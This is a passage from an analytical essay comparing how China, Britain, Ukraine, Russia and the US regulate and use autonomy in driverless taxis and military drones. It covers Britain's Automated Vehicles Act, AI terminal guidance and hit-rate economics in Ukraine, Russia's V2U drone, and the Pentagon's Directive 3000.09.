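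After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities reportedly paused new permits for driverless fleets nationwide, whereas California suspended only Cruise after the crash of October 2023. A national pause also holds back companies uninvolved in the failure, so China can withdraw state support more abruptly than an American regulator can withdraw a permit. But Pony AI has newly licensed cars in Shanghai, so any pause was temporary or incomplete.

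Chinese officials have been even stricter about privately owned cars. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed on an expressway seconds after its driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver, killing three people. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and tightened its control of software updates.

In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for trials on public roads. A Changan car may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on named expressways in Chongqing. An Arcfox, made by the state-owned carmaker BAIC, may do so at up to 80 km/h on named expressways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane, and the permits cover company fleets, not private buyers. These limits are much tighter than those on Tesla's supervised system in the United States.

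### Chinese military drones

The Chinese armed forces don't need a city's permission to fly an autonomous drone, but it is hard to establish how autonomous their drones are. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government anticipated a shift towards "intelligent" warfare. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew a swarm of 119 small drones in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launches dozens of them from tubes. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large uncrewed combat aircraft. The following month, Reuters reported, based on patents and procurement notices, that researchers linked to the military were working on target recognition and swarm coordination.

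This evidence doesn't show whether a person or software selects the targets. Drones that hold formation may be following preset instructions, and seeing an aircraft on a parade truck reveals little about its software. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones that could carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Advertising is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and Esper had reasons to stress the threat.

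Chinese defence officials have said that humans will stay in control of weapons. But China has published no detailed policy comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what "control" requires or who checks it.

In China, a taxi company needs a city's consent for each zone, while the armed forces appear to need only their own. This fits the view that regulation explains much of the difference. The evidence on actual use counts against that view, because China's most autonomous drones may be more confined in practice than its taxis. Apollo Go carries passengers every day without a driver, whereas no public evidence shows that China has used in combat a drone that selects its own targets. China last fought a major war in 1979, and in peacetime its forces can test weapons on ranges closed to civilians.

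### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has gone further than China in writing down who is responsible for what. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone watching the road. A vehicle drives legally if its risk of breaking traffic rules is acceptably low. The transport secretary must define "safely" in a statement of safety principles, and can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

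The principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, Waymo's usual benchmark. Mileage data for careful drivers alone is lacking, so regulators will have to rely partly on tests and judgement. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall. Driverless taxis could be safer per mile than human drivers and still fail to do this if, for example, they drew many passengers away from buses.

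Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually expected to be its maker or software developer. This company is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. If nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems.

| Event | Who answers under the Act |
|---|---|
| The software runs a red light | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's failure was the whole cause |
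| The person in the seat ignores a demand to take over | That person, once the time allowed has run out |
| The person parks illegally and walks away | That person |
| The company gives false safety information | The company, the person it named as responsible for the information, and any senior manager who consented |

The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance or fitness to drive. The user generally keeps this immunity even if the feature works outside its authorised area, unless the user tampered with the car or knew that somebody else had. The company therefore has a strong reason to make the feature switch off at the boundary. The immunity wouldn't have protected George McGee, the Tesla driver in the Benavides case, because it applies only to authorised self-driving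 features and Autopilot was driver assistance.

People injured by driverless cars in Britain can get compensation more simply than those in the United States. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 still governs civil claims, and that victims don't have to prove fault. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

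The government must have arrangements to investigate incidents and decide whether to act. It can order the company to change its practices, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend or narrow the authorisation after a single traffic offence. Separate inspectors look for causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do.

Under the British Act, a company's staff face the heaviest penalties for giving false safety information or withholding it. They can be imprisoned for up to five years, or up to 14 if this hid a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured somebody. Had the Act applied to Cruise, a manager who agreed to the company's false crash report could have gone to prison. The 14-year maximum would probably not have applied, because Cruise withheld the facts after the crash.

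### Pilots before the full rules

Most of this regime is not yet in force. Jones Day expects the remaining provisions to start taking effect in late 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, 2026). The part on passenger services took effect early, on 15 May 2026, so that companies could run pilots without a safety driver. The government presents the permits as a way to attract investment and create skilled jobs (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

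Officials review a pilot company's safety case and test its vehicle on roads, on a track and in simulation. The vehicle must be listed under the 2018 Act, which makes the insurance rules apply. The company must report safety incidents within 24 hours, in a format based partly on draft UN rules. The first permits will last 12 to 18 months, compared with up to five years once the full system is running.

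The Act requires every permit to name the areas it covers. For a service that resembles a taxi, each local authority that licenses taxis in those areas must also consent, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance to councils. This favours zones within one authority. Transport for London (TfL) licenses taxis for the whole capital, but Greater Manchester, where Pony AI is testing, has ten councils that have traditionally licensed taxis separately.

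London's first robotaxi service did not need the new driverless permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British firm Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the trip. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal Arizona crash, was in a similar position. At launch, no operator had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process.

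Part of the delay is political. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames infighting at TfL, a power struggle in City Hall and technical trouble. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), that TfL had promised guidance on when it would consent but had given no date for it. The committee wants TfL to take over the power to grant permits. It also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's streets, and it heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

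These doubts are reasonable, since Waymo's results vary between American cities. London's narrow, crowded streets may well be harder to drive on than Phoenix's. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) traces them to the city's medieval layout. Driverless pilots are the best way to find out, but a local veto can prevent them. The disagreement is also about what the cars are for, since on 3 December the London Assembly asked for research into using the technology mainly for public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

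### Boundaries without American law

Evidence from China and Britain makes it unlikely that American law is the main reason driverless cars are confined to service areas. Chinese companies don't face punitive awards like the one in Benavides, and city governments want their business, yet the companies still expand zone by zone. Britain has clearer rules than China or most American states on who pays after a crash, yet it had fewer driverless taxis than Guangzhou alone. Clear liability rules may help a company get insurance, but the company still needs software that is ready for new streets and consent from the local authority.

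State enthusiasm seems to matter more. It helped Pony AI connect its zones in Guangzhou, while divided authority has slowed companies in London. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Apollo Go began road tests there in July. The company already runs cars without drivers in China but is starting again in London with supervised trials. The comparison is imperfect because Apollo Go has had years to learn Chinese roads and only months to learn British ones.

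Chinese guidelines and the British Act both require a named area for driverless cars. Florida does not, yet Waymo and Tesla keep to zones there too. These limits therefore probably have a technical or commercial cause, which the laws reinforce. Britain could provide a better test of this after 2027, when carmakers can seek authorisation for self-driving features in private cars. The Act would allow an authorisation to cover every motorway in the country or just a single town, so the areas companies request will show how far they trust their own software.

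## Drone autonomy in the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, enemy jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot mid-flight, and the drone is usually wasted unless its software can carry on alone. This gives both the Russian and Ukrainian armies a reason to automate that no taxi company has. Taxi companies in China and Britain also need official approval before they can remove the driver from a car.

Drones now carry out most attacks in the war. CSIS put their share at roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in mid-2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gave a higher figure of 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He had a reason to favour a high number because he was then launching a venture to replace soldiers with robots (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

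### Jamming and crew sizes

A small strike drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, Russian forces use large jammers to disrupt wide areas and portable ones to protect the few hundred metres around a valuable vehicle or position. The portable jammers break the link during the final approach, when the pilot's steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

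Even when the link works, video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast-moving vehicle hard to hit. Each strike also requires three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officers and defence companies told CSIS that their main aim was to get people out of direct combat. Automation also makes it easier to replace skilled pilots. Training a pilot once took many flight hours, but a soldier can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. Ukraine's army wants to use fewer soldiers per strike, whereas American unions have fought driverless taxis partly to protect jobs.

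### What the software does and what people decide

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out where the drone is and keeps it on course | The target and the route |
| Target recognition | Marks likely targets in the video | Whether the object is a real target and worth attacking |
| Terminal guidance | Flies the last part of the attack | Which target to hit, and when to hand over control |
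| Coordination | Combines reports and video on one map | Which targets to attack, and with what |

The table lists these functions roughly in the order drone units adopted them, although Delta, Ukraine's main coordination software, is older than its AI features.

Navigation without satellites is an old technique that has become cheap. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons from November 2026, notes that in the 1980s Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine's long-range drones need something similar because they must cross a wide belt of jamming along the Russian border. One of them, the Lyutyi, reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of the route by itself, but in early 2025 people still steered most of its final approaches. Before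 each flight, analysts write its operators a 15-to-20-page plan covering the target and its defences. Like a Waymo taxi, the Lyutyi depends on a map that people prepared in advance.

Target recognition began with footage from roadside cameras, which a team of volunteers, later part of the defence ministry, used in 2022 to train software to spot Russian vehicles. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, those roads emptied and the software became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which vehicles are smaller and appear from other angles. Driverless taxis face a similar problem in a new city, but Russian units deliberately try to fool the software with camouflage and decoys, so Ukrainian developers have to keep retraining their models.

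With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and confirms a target, then hands control to the drone. The pilot may still be able to make small corrections while the link holds, but if it fails, the drone continues the attack and nobody can call it off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The pilot therefore does decide whether to attack, but has to do so early. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russia's cheap Molniya drone uses a basic version that follows whatever the operator picked without recognising what it is. The operator alone must therefore tell a military lorry from a farmer's.

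Delta is the software Ukrainian units use to share information. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas region. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, which commanders can view on a phone or tablet. It also helps units keep track of their own aircraft, which matters in a force with around 400 types of drone. Delta's AI puts the busiest video feeds first, but in early 2025 people still did most of the identifying and logging of what the feeds showed. A commander still decides whether to attack.

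Some critics doubt that these human decisions mean much. In an interview in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh calls the requirement for a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to faster software. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns that operators may "rubber-stamp" recommendations as the recommendations multiply. The objection is stronger for target recognition and coordination, where a person approves the software's proposals, than for terminal guidance, where the pilot usually has to find the target first.

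### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The March 2025 CSIS paper reports that about 10% to 20% of strike drones hit their targets under manual control, compared with about 70% to 80% when software flies the final approach. Elsewhere it gives hit rates of 10% to 15% for most missions with small, cheap drones and 30% to 50% for highly skilled pilots.

These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, which makes them more credible, but some of those interviewees sell the software. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. If the higher rate covers only drones that got close enough to lock on to a target, it leaves out those that crashed or got lost on the way. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable" distance of the chosen point,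 so a hit by a guided drone may disable a tank that a good pilot would have destroyed.

The comparison may also favor guided drones, which were scarce at the time, so commanders may have saved them for large, clear targets or given them to their best units. The paper's summary that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed is at the low end of its ranges, which imply 3.5 to 8 times. For a highly skilled pilot, the same ranges imply an improvement of only about 1.4 to 2.7 times.

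Purchasing decisions suggest that guidance helps, though the interviews may exaggerate how much. Russia now fits it to every mass-produced version of the Molniya, and Ukraine planned to buy many more guided drones after trying a small batch. Neither army would likely adopt guidance at this scale if it rarely worked, but these decisions don't establish whether the true success rate is 75% or 40%.

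### The cost of a hit

If the army loses every drone it launches, the average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate. For a $500 drone, a price chosen for illustration:

$500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300, and $500 / 0.75 ≈ $670.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. The table adds $100 to the price of each guided drone and includes a pessimistic case in which guidance only doubles an ordinary pilot's hit rate.

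| Case | Price per drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Guidance, as reported | $600 | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |
| Guidance, pessimistic | $600 | 30% | 3.3 | $2,000 |

For an ordinary pilot, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15% to 18%, so guidance makes economic sense even if the interview figures are badly wrong. The economic case is much weaker for a skilled pilot, who would still be cheaper than guidance in the pessimistic case.

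The labour saved may matter more than the money. A crew flies nearly seven missions for each hit at a 15% hit rate, compared with one or two at 75%, and every mission gives the enemy another chance to find them. The calculation leaves out the crew's pay and the risk to their lives, both of which strengthen the case for guidance.

Simple drones have also spread faster than sophisticated ones because they cost less. Bondar reports that Russia's Molniya drone first cost about $300, or about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link, while the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

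### Who bears the errors

Even at a 75% hit rate, one drone in four misses its target. If a quarter of Waymo's California rides in September 2026 had failed, that would have been about 380,000 failed trips, and the state would surely have stopped the service. A drone that misses usually costs the army a few hundred dollars, and the commander can send another. Much of this difference is unrelated to regulation, because a passenger wants every ride to end safely, while a commander wants enough hits for the money.

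The CSIS figures measure how often drones reach their targets. They don't show where the other drones explode or whether the targets were lawful, so the miss rate can't be read as the rate of attacks on the wrong people. An army can tolerate a high rate of misses and still have good reason to avoid killing civilians. But while the army itself loses a wasted drone, a misdirected one may harm people who had no part in deciding what error rate was acceptable.

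On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Its operators had directed it to the station, where its software was supposed to pick the exact target, apparently a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from autonomous Russian drones, which is consistent with her later statement if those victims survived or the evidence about them was weaker.

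The software's mistake is only partly to blame for the deaths. It changed where the explosion happened and perhaps who died, but people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Had the drone blown up the gas tanks there as intended, it could have killed as many people or more.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly good but indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for contacting an operator, and code in the onboard computer showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. Ukrainian officials supplied most of this information. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article doesn't cover the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

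The computer was a commercial Nvidia model that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Export controls have therefore done little to keep this kind of autonomy expensive.

### How Ukraine approves, buys and updates drones

In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone systems and 33 ground robots for military use. That is about one drone system every two days, whereas NHTSA took more than 11 months to decide on a commercial exemption for a single Zoox vehicle. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the Ukrainian count includes new configurations and some approvals may have covered small changes. But the army also has much less to establish, because it needs to know that a drone is useful but doesn't need to know that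 it is as safe as the one it replaces.

Ukraine can buy drone guidance separately from the aircraft. Companies sell small guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone, and the authorities have begun to register the modules as separate products so that the army can order them in bulk. A driverless taxi company, by contrast, typically matches its software to one or two vehicle models and tests them together. Brave1, a state-backed platform that opened in April 2023, coordinates the development of new military technology, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*.

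The first large order for drones with AI functions, in 2024, was for 10,000 drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an outside estimate, by Bondar, that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. Ukraine had not published a target.

When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the company behind Ukraine's network of listening stations needs about a week to record enough of the drone's sound, and then updates every station remotely. Hardware offers only a brief advantage because the enemy can copy a captured design within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software. In March 2026 the defence ministry let companies train AI models on its battlefield videos but not take copies away, according to *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models*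 (2026).

The ministry tests software before use. The team behind its recognition models checks them on a separate set of images that weren't used in training, including camouflaged and half-hidden vehicles. But the most important test is combat, and both armies gather much of their evidence by using the weapons. A taxi company, by contrast, has to show some evidence of safety before it carries passengers.

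Russia's experience shows why armies like to see drones work in combat before paying for mass production. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after they had worked at the front. Kronshtadt, a better-established Russian company, promised coordinated swarms in 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded them. By August 2025 it had lost a major investor, subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Testing drones in combat first makes an army less dependent on promises like Kronshtadt's, but drones that fail can endanger people near the target.

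### Rules on human control

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. Yet the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons, and in early 2025 it had no legal definition of them. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) sets out guidelines that draw on the Geneva Conventions, Ukrainian law and the ministry's own instructions on humanitarian law. These general rules apply to drone strikes as to any other attack, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

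A reported episode suggests that the prohibition still allows experiments. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes them as having full authority to find and strike targets. People later flew other drones over the area and saw that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit, Kokhanovskyy said. Since the attacking drones sent back no video, nobody could have known whether one of those soldiers was trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for the strike.

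Fedorov has also said that Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. According to Meduza, there were no reports of deaths from those tests by late August 2026. It isn't clear whether the ministry made an exception for them, changed its practice or interprets the rule narrowly. The ministry writes its own rule, so it can also decide how to apply it, while Waymo can't exempt itself from a condition that California has set.

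A draft law Russia published in March 2026 would regulate developers and users of AI but exempt defence and security. If adopted, it is due to take effect in September 2027. The draft is direct evidence that regulation treats civilian and military AI differently, but it can't explain the Russian drones already in use, which predate it.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that the war has left the requirement for a person to approve every strike "effectively dead". It proposes that commanders instead take responsibility for choosing the software and marking on a map where it may operate. The marked area would resemble a driverless taxi's service area in limiting where a mistake can happen, but Waymo's cars must avoid everyone in their zone, while a drone must work out which people in its zone it may attack. The boundary therefore helps only if the commander knows,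 throughout the operation, that no civilians are inside it.

### The dispute over Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that may be able to choose its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of it in June 2025, after first noticing it at an event in Kazan in September 2024. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated the claims but cautioned that they might not be true.

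The evidence that V2Us operate autonomously has since become stronger. The drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment, Bondar reports, but they carried a powerful computer and software that could recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

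The missing modem shows that no pilot was steering the drone, but it does not show that the software chose the target. A missile with no radio link can fly to a fixed point that somebody picked before launch. The recognition software makes it more plausible that the drone chose its target on arrival, since a drone that only had to reach set coordinates would have little use for such software.

Reports of how the V2U behaves are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked. But the V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Bondar also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising markings on each other's wings, but acknowledges inferring this from pictures.

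Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can also fly the V2U by video link, though this may be true only of versions with a modem. The article also gives a reason to doubt how well the software can choose targets. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive, but both armies move many of their soldiers in ordinary civilian vehicles. Unless the drone detects people in uniform getting in, it has little basis for telling a military car from a family's. A fully autonomous V2U could therefore still be bad at selecting lawful targets.

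Scepticism about the wider trend towards autonomy was reasonable in mid-2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives the example of the Tyuvik, a Russian drone that its developers call autonomous although operators choose its targets. The V2Us without modems and the Zaporizhzhia attack came later and make the trend harder to dismiss entirely. Nearly all the evidence still comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in portraying Russia as reckless and technically dangerous. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two drones from the Zaporizhzhia attacks were its products, but this does not show what software they ran.

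The latest V2Us probably choose their own targets. It is uncertain how many Russia has used and how often they choose correctly. Both questions matter more to people on the ground than whether the drone should be called "autonomous".

### Fibre-optic control and the continuing role of pilots

As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also counter jamming with drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The pilot's commands and the video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. A person can steer until impact and call off the attack at the last moment. The cable adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive and its flight is shorter. Bondar thinks terminal guidance gives similar protection without these drawbacks.

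The popularity of cables suggests that armies want drones that work under jamming, and don't much mind whether software or a person controls them. If jamming were the only problem favouring autonomy, cables might have been enough for many short flights. But each cabled drone still needs its own pilot, so an army short of trained people has a reason to prefer software even where a cable would work.

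Software also fails in ways that a pilot might not. Bad weather can disable sensors, and the software can fail to recognize fast or camouflaged targets. A failed autonomous drone can also reveal its technology to the enemy. In the attacks on Zaporizhzhia, some of the Russian drones didn't explode and landed largely intact, and Ukrainian experts examined their code and stored images.

Most drones still rely on pilots. Meduza reports that until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks was to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, and The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that AI was no longer an experiment but part of the combat system, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026). These accounts can all be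 true, because AI can be routine in navigation and terminal guidance while people still choose nearly all the targets.

In December 2024, Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry, sending dozens of ground robots and drones against Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The machines cleared mines and fired on the positions, and the surviving robots returned to the Ukrainian side. People operated the machines remotely throughout. An army can therefore take soldiers off the front line without using autonomous weapons, as long as it has enough operators and the enemy can't break their link to the machines.

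## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense, like Ukraine's defence ministry, writes its own rules on autonomous weapons, but it has published them in enough detail for outsiders to see what they require. Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive covers semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, from design to use in combat. It doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that a person steers all the way to the target. It also excludes software that isn't part of a weapon, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that helps analysts find targets.

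### Requirements for every weapon

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, this means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it by hand. A US government paper from 2018 said that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

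This flexibility is useful because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks may have hours to study the area first. But a standard that changes with the circumstances is hard to enforce, because almost any arrangement could be "appropriate" for some situation. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

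Developers must also test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the software changes after the main operational tests, they must check that critical safety features still work.

The directive sets no pass mark. It makes a senior official responsible for establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the published text contains no figures. A calculation like the one for Waymo's fatal crashes gives an idea of what a threshold would involve. Suppose, for illustration, that commanders would accept an attack on the wrong target in at most 1% of engagements. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent trials would be 0.99^n. This falls to 5% when

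n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.

About 300 trials without an error would therefore be enough for 95% confidence. At $600 per guided drone, the illustrative price used for Ukraine, the aircraft would cost about $180,000. A taxi company needs some 250 million miles without a death to reach the same confidence about fatal crashes. The weapon is easier to test in this sense because its users tolerate a much higher error rate. But the trials cover only the enemy tactics that the testers imagined, so a drone could pass all 300 and still fail every time against a new kind of decoy.

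A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get instructions, so it would have to break off. These limits resemble a driverless taxi's operational design domain, and breaking off resembles the taxi's safe stop. But the directive sets no maximum hours or square miles and leaves the limits to the commander's intentions, whereas Waymo needs the California DMV to approve its limits.

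Finally, military lawyers must review every weapon covered by the directive before the Pentagon buys or modifies it. They check whether it complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of armed conflict. The review can establish that troops could use the weapon lawfully, but not that a particular strike will be lawful, since that depends partly on who is near the target at the time. The people who order the strike or operate the weapon have a separate duty to follow the law.

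### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops can use them in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

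At the first review, the officials examine the design and the test plans. They must confirm, for instance, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. By the second review, they need test results and a full legal review. They also need evidence that operators are suitably trained and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

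The examples below are illustrations based on the directive's categories.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose | Not required |
| Ship's gun that selects and shoots down incoming missiles while a crew member can stop it | Not required |
| Jammer that selects enemy equipment by itself and does no physical damage | Not required |
| Gun that defends a base by selecting people as targets | Required |
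| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Required |
| The same drone, later given a substantially different set of targets | Required again |

Terminal guidance, already common on drones in Ukraine, therefore wouldn't need senior review under American rules. An American equivalent of Russia's V2U probably would, because the V2U appears to choose its own targets.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on how its developer classifies it. An armed service that treats a weapon as exempt must document its reasons. It can ask a Pentagon working group whether the weapon needs review, but the directive doesn't require it to. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so a drone like Anduril's Altius might avoid senior review even if it could select targets by itself. Commanders would then need approval before switching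 it to autonomous attacks.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. The general requirements for testing and legal review still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer confirm that either has taken place.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its briefing, though news reports have often described it as a ban. The Pentagon has never presented the 2023 directive as one. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for the directive, told reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

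The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which by definition don't need a person to select or approve each target. The common belief that it requires such a human "in the loop" is also mistaken.

A Defense Department official added to the confusion in June 2026 by saying that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop", as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be how American forces have used their weapons so far, but the directive doesn't require it, so they could abandon the practice without a change in policy.

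### What is known about the reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive came into force, officials said that no weapon had needed senior review. Perhaps nobody in the Pentagon was ready to field the kind of weapon subject to review, or every candidate fitted an exemption. Developers may also have kept a human in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review, in which case the directive would have limited autonomy without officials ever rejecting a weapon. But senior review clearly wasn't delaying many finished autonomous weapons.

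As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress has given itself the right to know more. Its annual defence policy laws now require the defence secretary to:

- tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days (law for fiscal year 2024);
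- report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (fiscal year 2025);
- notify Congress of any waiver under the directive (fiscal year 2026).

AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the waiver provision. All three laws give Congress information but not a veto, and none requires the Pentagon to tell the public. A waiver could therefore let an unreviewed weapon into service without voters hearing about it.

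### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change, so either a weaker senior review or stricter testing could be consistent with it.

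The Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have issued the update without publicity, in which case the defence committees should know under the 30-day rule. The 2023 text is the latest version available to the public, but it may therefore no longer be in force.

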